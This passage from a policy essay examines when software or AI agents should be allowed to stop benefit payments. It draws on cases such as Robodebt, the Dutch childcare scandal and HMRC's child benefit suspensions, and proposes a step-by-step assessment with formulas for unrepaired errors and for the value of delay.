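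Evidence from child protection is more encouraging. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The workers ignored mid-range scores and seldom changed a decision to match a score, often because they thought the algorithm lacked context. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial, with 4,681 observations, that gave child protection workers algorithmic support when they chose which reports to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%.

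These results are compatible with the caseworker experiment. A risk score is one piece of information about a family, and the workers could weigh it against other evidence. The caseworkers using the chatbot received a complete answer and had only their memory of the rules to check it against. An official who approves an agent's finished decision is usually closer to the position of the caseworkers using the chatbot.

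Better tools for checking may help. A default judgment is a court ruling against someone who did not respond to a lawsuit, and reviewers must check that the claim meets the legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that an AI assistant improved reviewers' accuracy by 6% and cut the time they spent on each requirement by more than a quarter. An agency could use similar software to look for reasons an agent's proposed suspension might be wrong.

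The assessment should not rely on whether staff like the tool. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) had eight unemployment claims officials in Colorado draft follow-up questions for old claims, with AI help in some weeks and without it in others. All eight called the tool useful. Across 788 drafts, it saved an average of four seconds, which was not statistically significant, and expert reviewers saw no clear improvement in quality.

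That trial tested drafting, not error-catching, but it also suggests that experiments may overstate how well human reviewers perform. Even without AI, the officials wrote better questions during the trial than staff had originally sent in the same cases, perhaps because they had no backlog or knew that researchers were watching. Approvers in a busy office may likewise catch fewer errors than approvers in a study. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most work on oversight consists of artificial checking tasks or conceptual arguments, so there is little evidence on how well officials supervise agents over months of ordinary work.

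### Approval and blame

Even an imperfect approver does some good. If an agent wrongly proposes to stop 200 payments and officials catch 30% of the errors, 60 households keep their money. Approval also slows the process down, which can be useful. Without it, an agent could stop 10,000 payments overnight. At five minutes a case, ten officials would need more than two weeks to approve that many suspensions, and the first families would probably phone before the officials had finished.

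Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, argues that some tasks need a particular person who is responsible for the result, even if software could do the work perfectly well. A claimant can ask that person for reasons, and a court or manager can hold them to account. Li means someone who is actually in charge of the judgment, which excludes an official who clicks "approve" on a decision they had no time to read.

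The main objection to human approval is that it can shift blame without reducing errors. The Tech Policy Press commentary *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* warns that a person may remain responsible on paper while relying too heavily on the machine. The agency can then attribute every decision to a human, who can point to the system's recommendation. The staff who suspended payments in HMRC's travel-data scheme were in a similar position.

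Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, suggest that fear of blame can also distort what officials do. In a Swiss field experiment using data from 2013 and 2014, 86 caseworkers handled 3,183 job seekers. Software predicted how long each person would be unemployed, and caseworkers saw the prediction for a random half of their cases. The aim was to direct help to people at risk of long unemployment, but caseworkers gave more attention to those predicted to find work quickly. Arni and Körtner attribute this to caseworkers' fear that a poor result in a supposedly easy case would make them look bad. The experiment did not observe this motive directly, but the explanation fits the pattern.

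They contrast this with earlier research on bail, which found that judges followed algorithmic recommendations partly because doing so protected them if a defendant reoffended. An official approving an agent's actions could face similar pressure. An official who overrides a suspension is clearly responsible for the mistake if the claimant turns out to be ineligible, while one who approves a wrong suspension can blame the software.

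*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which is mainly about policing, argues that an agency can't have both the full time savings of automated analysis and meaningful human review of it, because the review uses the time and expertise that the software was supposed to free up. That claim is too strong as a general rule, since checking a date of birth is quicker than assembling a case file, but it is much more persuasive for decisions that depend on reading the whole file.

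Approval is therefore most useful when the official has time to check, is free to refuse, and has evidence that the agent lacked. An official who saw only "income over limit" on Mrs Tate's file would probably have approved the suspension, but phoning her would have shown within a minute that the wages were not hers. Delaying the suspension and giving her proper notice would have revealed the same fact without a call, because the claimant is often best placed to recognise the mistake. For claimants who can't easily read or answer a letter, the agency would still need to call.

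### Agents in government so far

As of early December 2026, there is no clear public example of a government letting an AI agent decide benefit claims by itself. PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026) reports that US states are running unemployment claims and permits through AI, but that does not mean agents make the decisions. Ho and colleagues mention a state agency's claim that its system "taught itself" all the state's eligibility rules, but a system can learn rules without being authorized to stop payments.

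Staff shortages could change this quickly. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT official at the US Agriculture Department, said in October that the government no longer had the resources to keep a person involved in every AI task. He wanted agents to have "minimal privileges" and to run without a person only where the agency had a strong system for managing risk. Rojas was not talking about benefit decisions, but in a benefits office, an agent with minimal privileges might read claims and draft letters and have no command for stopping payments.

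## What the cases share, and an assessment built from them

Whether software should be able to stop a payment depends on what happens when it stops one by mistake. The documented failures suggest what an agency needs to find out before giving software that power. In this table, detection time runs from the start of the system until someone who could change it knew of the fault or had clear reason to suspect it. The last column shows the time from the start of the system until the main repairs ended or are expected to end.

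| Case | Decision | Restored | Compensated | Irreparable | Detection time | Years to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan unemployment insurance | Finding fraud, collecting penalties | $20.8 million in refunds | $20 million settlement; another of $55 million agreed | Homes, jobs and marriages | About a year | At least 11 |
| Australia's Robodebt | Raising debts | About A$751 million | Settlements of A$112 million and A$475 million | Deaths, hunger, years under accusation | 18 months at most | 13, if payments finish on time |
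| Dutch childcare benefit | Reclaiming whole years of benefit | Reclaimed money, cancelled debts | At least €30,000 per recognised parent | Homes, careers, years of family life | About 4 years | More than 14 |
| Arkansas home care | Cutting hours of care | Future hours | Almost $500,000, in a later case about appeals | Missed meals, washing and treatment | About 9 months | Never, for missed care |
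| Tennessee Medicaid | Ending health cover | Unclear | None ordered | Treatment people went without | Unknown | Unclear |
| HMRC child benefit | Suspending payments | Arrears for about 14,400 families | £3,200 to 51 people | Distress, weeks without the money | About 2 months | Less than 1 for most families |
| US death records | Recording a living person as dead | The benefit and the original record | None reported | Lost chances of work | Until the person notices | Weeks to years |

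The dates are approximate, but they show that officials in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands carried on after clear warnings, so late detection was often not the main problem. Better monitoring would have done little for the people affected unless somebody had a duty to act on the findings.

HMRC stopped much sooner, within weeks of families starting to phone in large numbers. It had received 40,537 matches from the Home Office and removed about 2,000 in early checks. Its pause at the end of October 2025 spared more than 14,000 of the rest an immediate suspension, according to the National Audit Office.

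### Where the cases differ

Governments could repay money but not missed care. Even repayment does not always undo the harm, because people use benefits to buy things they need on a particular day. A family with savings can wait three months for child benefit and lose almost nothing, but a family that buys food with it cannot.

The cause of the error affects how quickly an agency can correct it. If the data are wrong, someone usually has to check each case. If the rule is unlawful, the agency may be able to cancel every decision based on it, as Australia did with the averaged debts, but only if the error invalidates the whole decision. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions used faulty guidance for ten years to decide when carers had earned too much to receive Carer's Allowance. It can't cancel all the resulting debts, because some carers would have owed money under the correct rule too.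 It expects to review more than 200,000 cases to help around 25,000 people, according to UK Parliament's *Progress on responding to the recommendations from the Independent Review* (2026), a ministerial statement.

Some errors are also more visible than others. An agency can use complaints to monitor stopped payments, but it has to search for awards that were too low from the start and for false entries in databases.

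### The assessment, step by step

The agency should first establish that the decision is lawful, because no safeguard can make a debt valid if nobody owes it. The assessment then has seven more steps, applied here to the program that matched Mrs Tate to a stranger's wages.

1. **List the effects of a wrong decision by date.** The list should follow a household with no savings. Mrs Tate misses her rent 28 days after the council ends her award. She owes three months' rent by day 89, loses her flat on day 204, and her grandson changes school on day 246.

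2. **Mark each effect as restorable, compensable or irreparable.** The council can restore the missing rent and compensate her for court costs. The eviction is irreparable. The date of the first irreparable effect is the deadline for repair, which is day 204 here.

3. **Estimate detection time and add the time a correction takes.** Mrs Tate appealed on day 42 and waited 259 days for the tribunal, so the correction came on day 301, which was 97 days too late. If the total is later than the deadline, the agency cannot count that remedy as a safeguard.

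4. **Check the power, budget and records for correction.** A named official should be able to restore a payment the same day without waiting for an appeal. If a fault could wrongly end 2,000 awards of £400 a month for six months, the agency would need £4.8 million for arrears alone. It should also keep its records for longer than an error could stay hidden.

5. **Rehearse a mass reversal.** Staff plant a known fault in a copy of the system, then time how long it takes to find everyone affected, recalculate their awards and send test payments. The exercise should include people who have moved and awards that affect another benefit.

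6. **Choose a gate.** If the rehearsed correction comfortably beats the deadline, the software can act after notice and a delay. If it doesn't, an official with time and fresh evidence should decide, and payment should continue during any appeal.

7. **Set the conditions for stopping.** The agency decides in advance what would make it pause the system and who must do so.

The Carer's Allowance review shows why records matter. The faulty guidance applied from April 2015 to September 2025, and DWP has since deleted information about some of the older cases under data protection rules. The carers in those cases will have to come forward through an online form, which DWP aimed to open in late 2026. The government has provided £75 million for the review, about £375 per case. If DWP had logged which decisions relied on the guidance and what each carer had earned, it could have found the affected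 carers far more cheaply.

A stopping condition needs a number, or staff will explain each warning away. Suppose the agency expects 2% of decisions to be wrong, checks a random 200 each month, and pauses if it finds ten or more errors. If the true error rate were 2%, it would pause by chance in fewer than one month in a hundred. If the true rate were 10%, it would pause more than 99% of the time. The agency could also pause when calls double within two weeks or when tribunals reject the same reasoning three times.

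Starting slowly limits the damage before anyone reaches such a threshold. When HMRC restarted its travel matching in March 2026, it opened 50 enquiries a week at first, instead of thousands, and a separate team checked every case.

### An invented agency with 100,000 decisions

Suppose an agency wants to let software end 100,000 benefit awards a year, and 2% of these decisions are wrong, affecting 2,000 people. The agency catches 10% of the errors before they do harm and fully restores 90% of the people affected by those errors, or 180 people. The other 1,820 are not fully restored.

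The general formula is:

Unrepaired errors = decisions × error rate × (1 − share caught in time × share of those fully restored)

If a 30-day delay and regular audits raise the share caught in time to 60%, the agency restores 1,080 people and does not restore the other 920. The next table shows results for different inputs.

| Error rate | Caught in time | Fully restored, if caught | Unrepaired errors |
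|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 90% | 1,820 |
| 2% | 10% | 100% | 1,800 |
| 2% | 20% | 90% | 1,640 |
| 2% | 60% | 90% | 920 |
| 2% | 60% | 50% | 1,400 |
| 1% | 10% | 90% | 910 |
| 1% | 60% | 90% | 460 |
| 40% | 10% | 90% | 36,400 |

The error rate matters most, because halving it helps about as much as catching six times as many errors. Real systems have had rates far above 2%. In HMRC's pilot, 39% of the families whose payments were suspended were eligible.

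Catching errors in time comes next. Perfecting restoration saves 20 more people when the agency catches 10% of errors, but 120 more when it catches 60%. An agency that misses most errors would therefore do better to spend its money on catching them than on improving its refund process.

The formula counts people without measuring how severely each was harmed. Someone who gets their money back late counts as unrepaired, just like someone who has lost a home. To compare two systems properly, the agency should do the calculation separately for minor and severe losses.

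### How many wrong decisions come to light

British appeal data suggest the 10% figure is reasonable for a system that waits for claimants to complain, though it may look pessimistic. Since 2013, most people have had to ask DWP to reconsider a benefit decision before they can appeal. This extra stage reduces the number of cases that reach a tribunal, according to *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs* (2026), a report from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, an economics research body.

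DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) gives figures for the main disability benefit in England and Wales. Over five years, 28% of reconsiderations changed the award. Of the completed reconsiderations that followed an initial decision, 34% led to an appeal, and DWP conceded 19% of those appeals before the hearing. Across all social security and child support cases, claimants win 60% of hearings.

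Suppose 100 people are wrongly refused and half of them ask for a reconsideration. At these rates, DWP corrects 14 decisions at that stage. Seventeen people then appeal. DWP concedes three of those cases, and about eight people win at a hearing. That makes 25 corrections, but only the first 14 are likely to come before the person has gone without money for many months. If 20 people ask for reconsideration instead of 50, about six get an early correction, and if 80 ask, about 22 do.

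These rates cover everyone who challenged a decision, including people who were correctly refused. Someone with a good case should win more often, so the calculation may be too pessimistic. But it also assumes that half of people ask for reconsideration, and those who are ill or afraid of officials may be less likely to ask. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, a report by the legal reform charity JUSTICE, cites older figures in which 46% of claimants went on to appeal, though 67% of the appeals heard succeeded. JUSTICE takes this as a sign that there are more people with wrong decisions who do not appeal.

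Tribunals overturned only 3% of the initial disability decisions, but that figure leaves out claimants who gave up and those whose cases DWP conceded. When claimants appealed against its later reviews of existing awards, DWP conceded 45% of the appeals before a tribunal heard them. Some of those claimants may have sent new evidence, but the figure suggests that a careful second look finds many errors, and the agency could do this before stopping the money.

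Appeals are also becoming a slower way to find mistakes. *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* reports that new social security and child support cases rose by 55% in the year to April–June 2026, while completed cases rose by 9%. Benefits and Work's *More PIP appeals fail as waiting list quadruples in 4 years* reports that 53,000 appeals were waiting for the main disability benefit alone at one recent count, almost four times as many as in 2021.

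It is less certain that a delay and audits could raise detection to 60%. The best clue is HMRC's payroll check, which in the pilot cleared 27% of the eligible people among the matches before HMRC suspended any payments. The simpler check in the first rollout cleared 38%, but only after HMRC had stopped their payments. Giving claimants a month to reply should raise detection further, so 60% is plausible for visible errors when the agency also has good records. It is much too optimistic for errors that neither the claimant nor the records would reveal.

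### When waiting is worth its cost

If the invented agency's benefit is worth £400 a month, a 30-day delay would mean paying £39.2 million to the 98,000 people whose awards should have ended. The delay would leave 900 fewer people with unrepaired harm, at a cost of nearly £44,000 for each person spared that harm, before subtracting any money the agency recovers.

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed this trade-off using the example of a natural area that could not be restored once developed. If a developer builds now and later learns that the area was more valuable untouched, it is too late to preserve it. Waiting therefore has an extra value, called option value, because it keeps the choice open until more is known. The argument applies even to a planner who is not especially cautious and cares only about the average result.

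For a benefit termination, waiting is worthwhile when:

p × g × L > (1 − p) × C

Here *p* is the chance that the decision is wrong, *g* is the extra share of errors the agency can repair by waiting, *L* is the average lasting loss from an unrepaired error, and *C* is what the agency pays an ineligible person during the delay. *C* excludes payments to eligible people because the agency owes them that money anyway.

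In the invented example, *p* is 2%, *g* is 45% (900 of 2,000) and *C* is £400, so delay is worthwhile only if the average lasting loss exceeds about £43,600. A few evictions might cause a loss that large, but the average wrong termination probably doesn't. At HMRC in 2025, by contrast, about 60% of suspensions were wrong, and four weeks of benefit for one child costs £108. With the same *g*, waiting was worthwhile if the average lasting loss was more than £160.

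The agency can often improve the trade-off by delaying only the riskier cases. Suppose half the errors fall in 10,000 cases where the match is weak or the claimant is behind with the rent. The error rate in that group is 10%, and the required loss drops to £8,000. If one in five of the wrongly treated households in this group would lose their home, waiting is worthwhile as long as an eviction is at least as bad as losing £40,000. Reasonable people could disagree about whether it is, but the agency knows it has to make that judgement.

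Waiting has no option value if nobody learns anything while waiting, so a notice sent to an old address leaves *g* at zero. Phoning people may be a cheaper way to learn the same facts. At £10 a case, calling all 100,000 people would cost £1 million.

### Approving by software, refusing by people

One popular proposal is to let software approve claims and leave every refusal to a person. The case for it is strong, because applicants waiting for a first payment have nothing to live on. Ho and colleagues report that during much of 2020, more than a third of US applicants for unemployment insurance waited over a month for their money. Software that approves clear cases in minutes would also leave officials more time for the difficult ones.

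Carer's Allowance shows that a wrong approval may harm the claimant, contrary to what the proposal assumes. The benefit goes to people who spend at least 35 hours a week caring for a disabled person. In 2025–26 it paid £83.30 a week, and carers could earn up to £196 a week after tax and certain expenses. Someone who earned a penny more lost the whole week's payment.

*Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (Sayce, 2025) found that DWP had detected an earnings-related overpayment for one in five working claimants between 2019 and 2024. These overpayments show what can happen when an agency pays first and checks late, although they did not come from automated approvals.

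DWP had the means to check sooner. Since 2018, HMRC's payroll data had generated an alert when a carer's pay appeared to exceed the limit. For several years, DWP processed only about half of these alerts, because that was enough to meet the savings target in its business case. An algorithm sorted the rest by how likely they were to change an award. Unread alerts expired after 187 days, but each new alert about the same carer restarted that period. Sayce heard of one alert that had waited more than five years.

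When an official finally opened an alert, they could look back as far as 2019. In 2023–24, DWP identified 3,386 new overpayments of more than £3,000, including 339 of more than £10,000. Only a quarter of the alerts that DWP investigated in 2022–23 led it to detect or prevent an overpayment, so software should not have stopped payments at every alert. But DWP could have used each alert to warn the carer.

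The rule itself was also unclear. Suppose a carer's weekly earnings alternate between £150 and £230. Her average is £190, which is under the limit. But DWP's restrictive guidance meant that staff almost never averaged fluctuating earnings, even where the law allowed it. Counted week by week, she is over the limit 26 times a year and owes £2,166. Robodebt made the opposite mistake by averaging when the law required actual fortnightly income.

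Some carers may have repaid money that the same department owed them. Universal credit falls by a pound for every pound of Carer's Allowance, so a carer who was not entitled to the allowance has usually received too little universal credit. The computer systems for the two benefits did not work together, and carers had to ask for the arrears themselves.

The consequences went beyond repayment. Sayce heard from carers who gave up jobs they valued, and some reported considering or attempting suicide. These accounts came mostly from people who had been badly affected, so they do not show how common such harm was. The charity Contact reports in *Government to reassess Carer's Allowance overpayments* that half the families with a disabled child in its survey who had to repay the allowance stopped claiming it.

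The government now accepts that its guidance did not reflect the law, and DWP began reassessing cases on 13 April 2026. DWP kept collecting existing debts during the reassessment, according to Richmond Carers' *Unpaid carers impacted by unclear guidance to have debts cancelled* (2026), so some carers may still be repaying money that DWP will later refund. On 19 October a minister told parliament that most people needed to do nothing and that DWP would contact them if it needed more information (Milne and Timms, 2026, *Carer's Allowance*). The National Audit Office's *Update on Carer's Allowance* describes a new audit of whether DWP is bringing the problem under control.

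DWP is right not to make most carers apply. The Public Accounts Committee's *System failure in govt compensation schemes* (2026) reports a survey in which 76% of respondents found claiming from government compensation schemes distressing or retraumatising. That figure may be too high, because people with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond, but carers avoid the distress of claiming if DWP cancels their debts without requiring a form.

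Automated approval is therefore a good idea only if later recovery is limited. If the claimant gave honest information, the agency should not reclaim money that its own software wrongly awarded. If the claimant's circumstances change later, recovery could go back no further than three months from when the agency received the relevant data. For Carer's Allowance in 2025–26, that would have capped the debt at about £1,083. Sayce similarly recommended that, for past cases, DWP treat overpayments caused by its unclear rules as official error, which it does not recover.

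This protection would cost public money, and easy approvals attract fraud. An estimated $100 billion of US unemployment payments during the pandemic were fraudulent, about 11% of the total. The agency would need to verify identity and bank details before paying and keep the right to recover money from people who lied. It should also treat an award that is too low as a partial refusal. Otherwise software could approve £50 a week for someone entitled to £150, and no official would review the £100 shortfall.

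The refusals need watching too, because an official who receives only the claims software did not approve may assume something is wrong with them. The agency could mix in some unmarked claims that the software would have approved and see how often officials refuse those.

### Objections to the assessment

Delay can do irreversible harm. A person waiting for disability support may miss meals just like a person whose support has wrongly ended. The assessment should therefore list the effects of doing nothing as carefully as the effects of acting. Waiting usually keeps payments going when the decision is about ending support, but it holds them back when the decision is about a new claim, so a provisional payment may be the cautious choice for new claims. Carer's Allowance is an awkward case because carers' debts grew while the payments continued. An alert left unread for 187 days could add more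 than £2,100 to what a carer owed. DWP should have warned carers immediately but waited to hear from them before taking any money.

Staff also make wrong decisions, as they did when they applied the faulty Carer's Allowance guidance. An agency should therefore apply the same formula to its existing process. If staff get 4% of 100,000 decisions wrong and catch 10% of their errors in time, keeping the human process would leave 3,640 people with unrepaired harm, twice as many as the hypothetical software would.

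But a lower error rate does not by itself make software the better choice. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban argue that when automated systems fail, the harm is larger, the cause is harder to find, and people face more obstacles in contesting the result. Suppose staff make errors in 2.5% of cases and catch 30% of them in time, because claimants can talk to the person handling their file. They would leave 1,825 people with unrepaired errors, almost exactly as many as software with a 2% error rate that catches 10%. An agency that measures only accuracy would choose the software, but claimants would be no better off. Good logs could make the software the better choice by letting the agency correct a repeated fault for everyone affected.

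The hardest objection is that many reversible harms can outweigh a few irreversible ones. If a system makes 100,000 people each spend five hours on phone calls and forms, it wastes half a million hours, which a rule limited to evictions would ignore. Irreversibility should not automatically take priority. An agency would have its priorities wrong if it spent its whole budget preventing one lost tenancy while thousands of families waited weeks for food money.

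When a usually reversible harm affects many people, though, it is seldom reversible for all of them. If an agency delays 100,000 payments and one household in a thousand is about to be evicted, 100 families could lose their homes. Better data and simpler forms reduce the small losses for everyone, while a delay or a human decision protects the few who could suffer a permanent loss. The agency should publish separate totals for reversible and permanent harms and explain how it weighed them, rather than combining them in a single score.
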